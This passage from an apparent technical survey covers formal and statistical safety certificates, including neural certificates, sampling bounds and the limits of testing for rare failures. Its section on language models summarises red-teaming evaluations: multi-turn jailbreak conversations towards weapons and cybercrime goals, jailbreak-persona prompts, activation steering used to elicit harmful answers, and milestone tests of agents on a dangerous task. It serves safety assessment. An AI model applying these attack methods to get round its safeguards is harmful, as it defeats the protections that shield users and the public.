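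A neural certificate is a proof if a verifier has soundly checked its conditions at every state. It then gives a sound probability bound, level 9 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, even though the network came from a random training process. If someone has checked the conditions only on samples, the network is a candidate, or at best the basis for a statistical certificate. Abate mentions recent work that drops the exhaustive check and accepts that weaker guarantee. Researchers use the term "neural certificate" in both cases, so readers have to look at how the conditions were checked.

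"Every state" also needs care, because researchers usually train the network on a bounded box of states. Cao and colleagues warn that the theorems behind two popular certificates fail if the system can leave the box, since the expected next value then depends on states where V is undefined. One repair is to count leaving the box as a failure, but this makes the bound useless for some systems. For example, if a network is trained on backlogs between −100 and 20, the backlog drifts downwards and will certainly pass −100 eventually, which would count as a failure. The engineer would need a separate argument about what happens below −100.

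The loop can also fail. Cao and colleagues tried it on two two-dimensional systems, one of them a predator–prey model, and it found no valid certificate for either. For the predator–prey model, a conventional solver took about six seconds to find a polynomial certificate guaranteeing a success probability of at least 90%. The comparison somewhat favors polynomials, because the researchers limited the neural networks to two hidden layers of four or eight neurons and the loop to ten rounds. Still, polynomials are the better first choice for a small polynomial system.

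### How many cells a sound check needs

One way to cover the states between grid points is to use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. Let g(x) be the expected next value of V minus its present value. The certificate requires g to be at most 0 everywhere. Suppose moving every coordinate by at most r changes g by at most Lr. If g is at most −Lr at the centre of a cell that extends r in each direction, then g is at most 0 throughout the cell.

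The cost follows directly. If training has pushed g down to −δ or lower at every centre, the verifier can use cells with r = δ/L. An n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 then needs

(L / 2δ)^n cells.

With L = 10 and δ = 0.1, each axis needs 50 cells. That makes 2,500 cells in two dimensions, 6.25 million in four, and 2.4 × 10^20 in twelve, which would take about 7,700 years to check at a billion cells a second. The network replaces the table of values that a Hamilton–Jacobi solver keeps in memory, but the verifier still has to check every cell.

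In practice L is hard to estimate accurately. It depends on how fast the network and the system can each change, and the simplest bound for a network, the product of its layers' limits, is often far too high. In twelve dimensions, overestimating L by a factor of two multiplies the number of cells by 4,096.

A tight failure bound makes verification even harder because it leaves little margin. The perfect certificate for the backlog has no margin, since its expected next value equals its present value. The function 1.9^(x−20) has a margin of 1.6% of V, but V is so small near a backlog of 0 that the margin there is only about 4 × 10^−8. On a continuous system with similar numbers, a verifier using cells of equal size would need an impractically large number of them. Training the network to represent the logarithm of V helps because the verifier can then work with the relative margin.

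Vertovec and colleagues bound the network, its gradient and the system's equations by linear functions over each region, in the manner of linear bound propagation. They split a region only when the bounds are inconclusive, rather than dividing the space into equal cells. They checked barrier functions for six systems without randomness, on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, and certified all of them completely. On the easiest system, their method took 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas that earlier work relied on, took 635 seconds. dReal timed out on two others, including one whose certificate had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The new method checked that certificate in 145 seconds.

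The number of regions, and with it the computation required, can rise quickly. Five of the systems needed between 1,432 and 25,446 regions. The sixth needed 3,026,098 and took 36 minutes. It appears to be the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart. The cart-pole has four state variables (the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole), while most of the other systems have two. The specification required the cart to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. Because the check covered only a limited range of speeds and angles, a user would also have to confirm that the certified states do not reach the limits of that range.

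Vertovec and colleagues found that regions where B or its rule is close to 0 need the most splitting. In n dimensions, these regions lie near surfaces of n − 1 dimensions. Adaptive splitting therefore saves roughly one dimension's worth of cells, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with n.

### Neural certificates for circuits

The most impressive results so far concern digital hardware. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained neural ranking functions to prove that circuit designs behave correctly for ever. One example is a controller that repeatedly fills and empties a buffer that holds up to seven packets. The specification requires the buffer to be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often.

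The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that from some moment on the buffer is never full again. The network gives each state of the controller a number, and under this supposition the number drops at every clock cycle: 14, 13, 12 and so on down to 1, the value at which the buffer is full. In effect, the number counts the cycles that remain. If the buffer never filled up, the number would fall for ever, which is impossible because a circuit has finitely many states. The same argument, with a second function, rules out a buffer that is never empty again.

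Training uses random simulations of the circuit and continues until no sampled step breaks the rule. Giacobbe and colleagues then round the network's weights to integers and use a single solver query to check whether there is any state, reachable or not, from which one clock cycle breaks the rule. If there is no such state, the design is correct. The solver handles the circuit's arithmetic symbolically, so it does not have to check the states one at a time.

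The evaluation covered 194 tasks derived from ten standard designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The network had two hidden layers, of eight and five neurons.

| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv (academic) | 117 |
| ABC (academic) | 57 |

With less than eight minutes per task, the neural method completed as many tasks as nuXmv did in five hours. Its certificates are full proofs because the solver checks every possible step.

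The advantage was uneven. On a video controller, the commercial tool solved all ten tasks, while the neural method solved none because training got stuck before the penalty reached zero. On a serial transmitter, the neural method took a few minutes, while the other tools finished in under a second. Neural certificates did best on designs with a lot of arithmetic, such as counters, where a small network can represent the simple numerical pattern that explains why the circuit works.

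### Certificates as a by-product of training

Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller (a policy) by rewarding good outcomes, already produces a value function. This function estimates the total future reward from each state, giving later rewards less weight. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, the value function can be turned into a certificate.

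Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at its goal, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A robot that stays at its goal forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot that will arrive in d steps has a value of 10 × 0.9^d. Subtracting the value from 10 gives 0 at the goal, 1 one step away, 1.9 two steps away and 2.71 three steps away. This difference decreases with every step towards the goal, as a ranking function does. The theorem extends the idea to random systems and to all ω-regular properties, and it also holds for continuous states.

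The theorem assumes that the policy already satisfies the specification with probability 1 and that the expected time to reach the rewarded states has an upper limit. It also concerns the exact value function, whereas reinforcement learning on a large system yields an approximation, which a developer would still have to verify over the whole region. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on small grid worlds, where they could solve for the values directly and confirm the results with a conventional probabilistic model checker. These experiments show that the construction works, but they provide no evidence about scaling, because ordinary enumeration also works on a finite grid.

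### Can neural certificates overcome the curse of dimensionality?

Zeroth Research, a non-profit organisation in Birmingham whose team includes Giacobbe, received £1,168,007 from ARIA to develop certificates for systems with random behaviour. *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, the project's funding page on Manifund, gives its goal as "to overcome the curse of dimensionality" in verifying complex AI systems that interact with the physical world, and describes the curse as the team's biggest challenge. Ammann is more measured and calls neural certificates "a promising alternative approach" for systems where writing a certificate by hand is hopeless. But ARIA's programme also aims to model systems whose states need infinitely many numbers to describe.

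The hope is justified for storage. A table with 100 points per axis in twelve dimensions would take 4 × 10^24 bytes, while a network with twelve inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons has about 5,000 weights and takes 20 kilobytes. Finding the weights also takes much less computation than filling in the table, because training needs only samples. But training can fail on a system that other methods handle easily, as the video controller shows.

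The weak point of neural certificates is checking them. Ammann writes that the validity of such a certificate "can be checked far more cheaply than it can be found". This is true of an ordinary formal proof, which has every step written out, but a neural network alone doesn't include those steps, so the verifier has to search for a proof that the rule holds everywhere. In the hardware experiments, training was faster than checking on 97% of the tasks, and at least ten times faster on 46%. A developer can have the verifier record its reasoning, region by region, so that a small trusted program can confirm it later, but somebody still has to run the original search, and the record may be enormous.

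The curse of dimensionality cannot be overcome in general. The worst-case hardness of verifying ReLU networks applies here too, and checking hardware designs against specifications of this kind is harder still. The claim is reasonable only for systems with structure that the certificate can share. Suppose a twelve-dimensional system consists of six two-dimensional parts, each influenced by one neighbour and each with its own small certificate. The rule for each part then involves four variables. With 50 cells per axis, the whole check covers 37.5 million cells and takes a fraction of a second instead of 7,700 years, and the failure bound for the system is the sum of the bounds for the parts. This would not work if the parts were tightly coupled, which is true of any contract between components.

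So far, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one on the funding page. Neural certificates can outperform established tools on circuits with regular arithmetic, and they have made sound checks practical for continuous systems with a few dimensions. A direct test would measure how the time for a sound check grows across one family of systems, such as power networks with two, four, eight and sixteen generators, with the required failure bound held fixed.

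## Guarantees obtained by random sampling

Random testing avoids the exponential growth that makes sound checks infeasible when there are many dimensions. The number of tests a statistical certificate needs depends only on the maximum failure rate the engineer wants to show and the confidence required. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, recommend statistical guarantees partly for this reason. They add that failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to expect a perfect model.

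A guarantee obtained by random sampling always refers to a particular distribution of situations, which software engineers call the operational profile. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same idea when it measures reliability as the probability that a system fails on a random demand.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a random run with probability p, and a tester wants to show that p is at most ε. If p is really larger than ε, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1−p)^N, which is less than (1−ε)^N and therefore less than e^(−εN). This chance is at most β whenever

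N ≥ ln(1/β) / ε.

If a tester fixes N in advance and issues a certificate only when all N runs succeed, the probability of issuing a false certificate is at most β. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, although a larger system takes longer to simulate.

| Failure rate to show | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,382 |
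| 1 in 10,000 | 29,958 | 138,156 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 3.14 million | 14.5 million |

Raising confidence takes far fewer extra runs than certifying a lower failure rate. Cutting β from 5% to one in a million takes less than five times as many runs, while cutting ε by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many. For a power grid with a target failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, the tester would have to simulate about 30,000 years of operation at β = 5%.

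Fixing N in advance matters, because a tester who starts counting again after every failure will eventually see 300 clean runs in a row from almost any system. A tester who does see failures can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934. After k failures in N runs, the upper bound is the value of ε at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly β:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i) = β,

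where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With k = 0, this becomes (1−ε)^N = β, the zero-failure case.

For the backlog of jobs, the supermartingale 2^(x−20) bounded the failure probability by 2^−20. Matching that bound at 95% confidence takes about 3.14 million runs without a failure. The tester also has to cut each run off after a finite number of steps. Runs in which the backlog reaches 20 take 60 steps on average to get there, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them take more than 200, so a cut-off at 200 steps misses very few failures. But these figures come from analysing the model, and the simulations alone support a claim only about the first 200 steps.

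The tester will also probably not get the certificate. Since 2^−20 is the exact failure probability, 3.14 million runs contain three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is 5%. With three failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 1 in 405,000, which is correct but 2.6 times as high as the proved bound. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate much lower than the one being certified.

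### Fitting a certificate to samples

The zero-failure formula assumes that the tester chose the system or certificate before drawing the samples. If an engineer uses the samples to choose the certificate, its agreement with them is weaker evidence. In 2005, Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi published the scenario approach, a way to calculate how many extra samples make up for this. The engineer writes the certificate as a function with k adjustable parameters, such as the coefficients of a polynomial barrier function, and draws N random states, each of which imposes one constraint on the parameters. A solver then finds the parameters that minimize a chosen objective while meeting all N constraints.

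The theorem requires a convex problem, which means that if two choices of parameters meet a constraint, so does every weighted average of them. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, give a sufficient number of samples:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + k).

With ε = 0.01, β = 10^−6 and k = 50, this comes to about 12,800 samples. A certificate fixed beforehand would need 1,382.

The number of parameters matters because a convex problem with k parameters has at most k support constraints, the sampled constraints that determine the solution. The solver would have found the same parameters without the other samples, so those samples act as a test that the certificate passed. For any particular k samples, the chance that they produce a certificate with a violation level above ε and that it still passes the other N−k is at most (1−ε)^(N−k). Nobody knows beforehand which k samples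 will determine the solution, so the proof adds up this chance over all possible choices. A sharper theorem by Campi and Simone Garatti reduces the 12,800 samples to about 9,100.

The two probabilities refer to different random draws. β limits the chance that the N samples are unrepresentative, while ε limits the chance that the constraint fails at one further state, drawn from the same distribution after the engineer has fixed the certificate. If the constraint is the one-step rule of a supermartingale, ε limits the share of states where the rule fails, not the share of runs that end in failure. A run of 1,000 steps can visit 1,000 states. Even if each of them has the sampled distribution, keeping the chance of meeting a state where the rule fails below 1% requires an ε of about 10^−5, and about 12.8 million samples.

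Training a neural certificate isn't a convex problem. The finished network may depend on every sample, so the number of support constraints has no limit, and using the number of weights as k is unjustified. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) points out that any proven upper limit on the number of support constraints can replace k in the theorem. Researchers can sometimes find such limits for non-convex problems. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) extends the method beyond convex problems to help decide which power stations to switch on.

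For a neural network, it is simpler to train on one set of samples and test on another. The engineer freezes the network, draws 1,382 fresh states and accepts the network only if the rule holds in all of them. This gives the same ε and β as the scenario example, however many weights the network has. If the test fails, the engineer must retrain the network and draw a new test set, and each new attempt can add β to the chance of a false certificate.

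### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking tests specifications about whole runs of a system. The engineer writes the specification as a formula that a program can evaluate on a finite run, such as "the frequency stays within its limits for 24 hours". The program simulates independent runs and counts how many satisfy the formula. It then either estimates the probability that a run satisfies the formula, with a confidence interval, or tests whether that probability is above or below a threshold.

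The second option can take fewer runs because the program may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the engineer wants to accept a controller that fails on at most 0.1% of days and reject one that fails on at least 0.2%, with an error rate of about 1% either way. The standard sequential test compares how likely the results so far would be under each rate. It accepts after about 4,600 failure-free days, plus about 690 more for each failure. It rejects if seven failures occur in the first 100 days. Either answer counts as correct for a controller whose failure rate falls between the two.

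The method assumes that the simulator draws runs from the right distribution and that each run can be checked against the specification after a finite number of steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a system reaches some state within a bounded time. The method therefore could not certify that the backlog never reaches 20, only that it doesn't reach 20 within a chosen number of steps.

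### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of any predictor. Suppose a neural network forecasts the next day's lowest grid frequency. An engineer sets aside 99 days that the network was not trained on and records how far off each forecast was. The 95th smallest of these 99 errors becomes the margin. The method assumes that the new day is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 days is equally likely. The new day's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the margin with probability at least 95%. This guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, though the margin will then be wide.

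The 95% is an average over the new day and over all the sets of 99 days that the engineer might have used. For about one such set in forty, the margin covers fewer than 90% of new days. To make a statement about the set actually used, the engineer needs both ε and β. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) derives that statement and arrives at the same equation as the Clopper–Pearson method. It also proves that conformal prediction with a separate calibration set reduces to the scenario approach, so the choice between the two is mostly a matter of convenience.

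### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling needs about 1/ε runs to produce one failure of probability ε. Importance sampling instead simulates runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, that makes failures common. To correct for this, the tester weights each failing run by its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of runs, estimates the real failure rate.

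In the backlog example, a tester can swap the two probabilities, so that the backlog rises with probability 2/3. Every run then reaches 20. Each rise multiplies a run's weight by ½ and each fall multiplies it by 2. A run that gets from 0 to 20 has exactly twenty more rises than falls, so its weight is always 2^−20, and one run gives the exact answer. The swapped probabilities are a perfect proposal only because the tester already understood the system well enough to write down its certificate.

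A proposal distribution has to give some probability to every failure that can happen. If it rarely samples one kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains a procedure that guards against this, developed by Elizabeth Dietrich and colleagues in 2026. A statistical model first learns roughly where the boundary between safe and unsafe situations lies. The tester then draws some runs from the suspicious region and the rest from normal operation. If half of the runs come from normal operation, no weight can exceed 2, which lets the tester compute an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. In simulations of a car's adaptive cruise control and of a quadrotor drone, the procedure gave tighter bounds than ordinary testing.

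A guaranteed bound still gains less from importance sampling than an estimate does. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 runs, half sampled from normal operation and half targeted by importance sampling. If the targeted runs never visit some region, only the other 5,000 can find a failure there. At 95% confidence, the tester then cannot rule out a hidden failure with a probability of 0.06%. The tester can justify an upper bound below that only by knowing something about where failures can occur.

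### Learned reachability in nine and twelve dimensions

DeepReach, a toolbox Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a neural network to approximate the value function of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It penalises the network for violating the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states, and so avoids storing a grid. The trained network comes with no guarantee and may label unsafe states as safe.

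Lin and Bansal checked such a network for three vehicles that move at constant speed and steer to avoid one another. The state has nine dimensions, two coordinates and a heading for each vehicle, and a grid with 100 points per axis would take up four exabytes. They drew 3,684,118 random states from a region that the network labelled safe and simulated the vehicles from each one. That is exactly the number of collision-free runs needed for ε = 10^−5 and β = 10^−16. The largest region with no simulated collisions made up 56% of the state space by volume, and they could certify it as 99.999% safe. By accepting some collisions, they could enlarge the region to 81% of the volume, with certified safety of 99.974%.

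Picking a region after seeing the results would normally undermine the stated confidence. Here β is 10^−16, so even choosing among a million regions would raise it only to 10^−10. Requiring such high confidence only slightly lowers the share of the region that can be certified as safe. In one test where 731 simulations ended in a collision, at least 99.979% of the region is safe with 90% confidence. With β = 10^−16, that figure falls to about 99.973%.

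Simulations can also improve the network. Lin and Bansal retrained it on their results and then certified the largest region they could at 99.99% safety, again with β = 10^−16:

| System | Dimensions | Certified volume before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

These percentages refer to states drawn at random from the certified region, which may differ from the states that the vehicles usually reach. Unlike an exact Hamilton–Jacobi solution, the certificate doesn't cover the worst possible disturbance, because each simulation includes only one disturbance. The three vehicles had no disturbances, and Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work.

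Smith and colleagues applied sampling to drone racing in twelve dimensions, where a learned controller must overtake an opponent safely. They first simulate pairs of nearby starting states and record how far apart each pair drifts. A state passes if the simulated flight from it keeps a margin larger than the largest drift recorded. This test rejects many safe states, so during the race the drone also samples a ball of states at the edge of the certified region. If any simulated flight from the ball fails, the drone shrinks the ball to exclude its starting state and samples again. Outside the certified regions, a conventional planner takes over. In simulation, this combination overtook safely more often than the methods it was compared with.

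The guarantee for the first test is weaker than it appears from the theorem. The proof limits the drift at each time step with violation level ε, but it needs all these limits to hold at once. The combined violation level can therefore reach ε times the number of steps, unless the engineer fits all the limits together and counts each one as a parameter. Each round of sampling during the race also adds β. Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole search to future work, but making β smaller would fix this with little extra work.

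### Certifying language models

Language models have too many possible prompts to check one by one, so testers estimate a model's failure rate from a random sample. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws N prompts from it independently, counts the acceptable responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. The meaning of the interval depends on the choice of prompts and on what counts as a failure.

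Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to whole conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*. They chose 68 harmful goals in cybercrime and in chemical and biological weapons, wrote 100 less harmful questions related to each goal, and linked questions with similar meanings. They then defined four distributions over conversations. The first picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, a text designed to get round a model's safety training. The second and third follow random paths along the links. The fourth moves towards the harmful goal when the model answers and away when it refuses. A conversation counts as a failure if GPT-4o judges that any response reveals the harmful information.

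The study sampled 50 conversations for each goal and distribution and computed 95% confidence intervals for the probability of failure. For DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, the median interval for cybercrime with jailbreaks was 72.1% to 93.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval for chemical and biological weapons was 0.1% to 10.6% under all four distributions. These results can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because even 50 conversations without a failure leave an upper limit of 7.1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations per goal, all without a failure.

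Sampling whole conversations has an advantage over certifying single turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that a simple per-turn guarantee weakens exponentially as the conversation gets longer. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, the guaranteed probability that all fifty turns of a conversation are safe is only about 61%.

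*BEAVER* (2025) combines the two kinds of assurance by computing deterministic bounds on a model's behaviour for each prompt and using sampling only to estimate how many prompts are risky. Each prompt pairs a request with an adversarial instruction, such as a jailbreak persona. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy test were risky for each of five models. In the toxicity test, the lower limits ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 83–90% for three other models.

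A tester can also fix the prompt and study the randomness of the model's responses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible responses as a tree in which every branch adds one token (a word or part of a word) with a known probability. Once a partial response is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. The search uses the model's internal activations to decide which branches to explore first, but the bound holds however the branches are chosen.

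In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response failed if it named any of three acids. At the standard setting for temperature, which controls how random the responses are, a search for failing responses proved a failure probability of at least 4 × 10^−7. Ordinary sampling found no failures and gave an upper limit of 5.2%. These figures differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and the true value could be anywhere between them. Part of the gap is due to the small budget of 1,000 tokens, which allowed only about 70 sampled responses. The search does not replace the sampling limit with a proven upper bound, because a response that starts harmlessly may still become harmful, and each complete harmless response accounts for only a tiny part of the total probability.

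In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show why rare responses matter. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests.

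Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed. The samples come from a mixture of the original model and a copy with a vector added to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. Including the original model ensures that every possible answer keeps some probability. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound on those probabilities.

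Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^−12, but among 25 rewordings, the one most likely to get a harmful answer had an estimate of 0.15%. The first number is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling, so some of the difference may be estimation error. Even so, a certificate for one prompt is poor evidence about another prompt with the same meaning.

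AI agents raise a further problem because they can try a long task many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which Mary Phuong and colleagues had divided a dangerous task into four milestones. Two Gemini 1.0 models started ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and every run failed. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would show with 97.5% confidence that a single attempt succeeds at most 8.8% of the time. Testing the milestones separately lowers the limit to about 1 in 16,600 for passing all four in a row, provided that the success rate at each milestone is no higher in real use than from the prepared state.

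Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make while its chance of completing the task stayed below 1%. The record supports up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The test cannot show whether the prepared states represent the situations that agents reach by themselves. Axel Højmark and colleagues also reported in 2024 that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete a whole task.

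## What sampling cannot rule out

The number of samples a statistical certificate needs does not depend on the number of dimensions. Random sampling avoids the curse of dimensionality by supporting a weaker claim than a proof does. A certificate with ε = 10^−6 allows failures in one millionth of the space, and when there are many dimensions, a region that small can stretch most of the way across the space.

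### From the average case to the worst case

Suppose a system's state has d variables, each between 0 and 1, so the possible states form a cube of volume 1. A safety condition, such as the one-step rule of a supermartingale, requires g(x) to be at most 0 at every state x. An engineer samples states uniformly and obtains a certificate that the condition fails on at most a fraction ε of the volume. How large could g be at the worst state?

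It could fail by any amount, unless the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast g can change. If g reaches a positive value v at some state, it is also positive at every state closer than v/L in each variable. Even if the worst state is in a corner, these states fill a smaller cube with sides v/L and volume (v/L)^d. That volume cannot exceed ε, so

v ≤ L·ε^(1/d).

This is the tightest limit that follows from this information, because a function that peaks in one corner and falls away at the maximum rate reaches it exactly.

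| Dimensions | Worst possible violation at ε = 10^−6 | ε that limits the violation to 0.01L | Clean samples for that ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001L | 10^−4 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 0.1L | 10^−12 | 3 × 10^12 |
| 12 | 0.32L | 10^−24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.87L | 10^−200 | 3 × 10^200 |

In 100 dimensions, a region that covers 87% of the range of every variable takes up a millionth of the volume. In twelve dimensions, limiting the violation to 0.01L requires ε = 10^−24, and a grid with 100 points per axis has 10^24 cells. A regular grid can give the same limit with fewer checks than sampling, because 50 cells per axis are enough. That takes 2.4 × 10^20 checks and involves no β.

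Lin and Bansal's certificate for three vehicles covers a nine-dimensional state space with ε = 10^−5. If the certified region were a cube, an unsafe pocket spanning 28% of the range of every variable could fit within the 0.001% of the volume that the certificate allows to be unsafe. The certificate would still be correct, because it concerns a randomly chosen starting state rather than every starting state.

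Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) prove a more general conversion in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*. If the sampling distribution gives every ball of radius r a probability of at least q(r), the worst violation is at most L times the radius at which q equals ε. For uniform samples from a cube, q(r) is r^d, which gives the formula above. They note that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, which "appears to be an inherent feature" of the approach.

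They also construct a problem in which the sampled solution is certain to be wrong. Suppose the power supply to a district can be anywhere between 0 and 1 megawatt, and an engineer wants the largest fixed load that the supply will always cover. The right answer is 0. An engineer who samples 1,000 days will choose the lowest supply seen on any of them, which is always above 0. The load then exceeds the supply on about one day in 1,000. More samples make such days rarer, but no finite number eliminates them. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) likewise needs Lipschitz continuity and other regularity assumptions to connect a sampled solution to the worst-case problem.

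The conversion is less discouraging if only a few variables matter. If g depends on just two of the twelve variables, every failure extends across the full range of the other ten, and the exponent is 1/2 instead of 1/12. But the engineer has to know from analysing the system that the other ten don't affect g.

Ordinary software may have no useful L. A program can handle one number correctly and crash on the next. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers cannot rely on continuity when they validate software. A ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, but it may be so large that the formula gives a useless limit.

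### Failures too rare to test for

Some requirements are too strict to verify by testing, even when they don't cover the worst case. Regulators want certain safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft to fail less than once in 10^9 hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that equipment meets the requirement takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

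NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10^10 hours on average, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

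They then examined two possible shortcuts. A reliability growth model extrapolates from the failure rates that engineers observe as they find and fix bugs. In data from six programs, the failure rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of bugs removed. Even if that trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

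The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, a system that runs once a second fails with a probability of about 10^−8 per hour. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, that probability could be as high as 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. Anyone who multiplies an AI model's failure rate by the failure rate of its monitor is also assuming that the two fail independently.

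Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it even odds of running another t hours without one. For even odds of a billion hours, they would have to watch it for a billion hours. A tester who has time for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million must give the program roughly those odds before the test begins.

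### Faster tests and prior evidence

Accelerated testing helps some systems a lot. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, a system that receives one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. It doesn't help a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second, because the test takes as long as the flight.

Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors can simulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, and say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They think the main doubt now concerns the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. If there is a 1 in 1,000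 chance that the oracle misses an entire class of failures, no number of clean runs can remove that doubt.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed, but the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), this is why most such methods for testing self-driving cars handle only short scenes with a few moving objects.

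Prior evidence can also replace some of the testing. Human drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. With ordinary statistics, the answer is 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, even under the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that belief. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the figure rises to 476 million.

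This is a real saving, but the 90% needs support, such as from a simple backup system that engineers have verified. In this method, no amount of failure-free driving supports a failure rate below the one that the assessor had some initial confidence in. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also found that logs which count failures without distinguishing missed hazards from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously.

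How much these limits matter depends on the reliability target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. That seems right. The 1993 papers show that black-box testing alone cannot support the most demanding claims about fast, complex systems. The replies do not overturn this result, because they either add other evidence or apply to slower systems and less demanding claims.

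### When conditions change after the test

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that real use resembles the test. Distribution shift, a change in how often different situations occur, can break this assumption even when none of the situations are new. For example, a grid controller may face heatwaves more often in use than it did in training.

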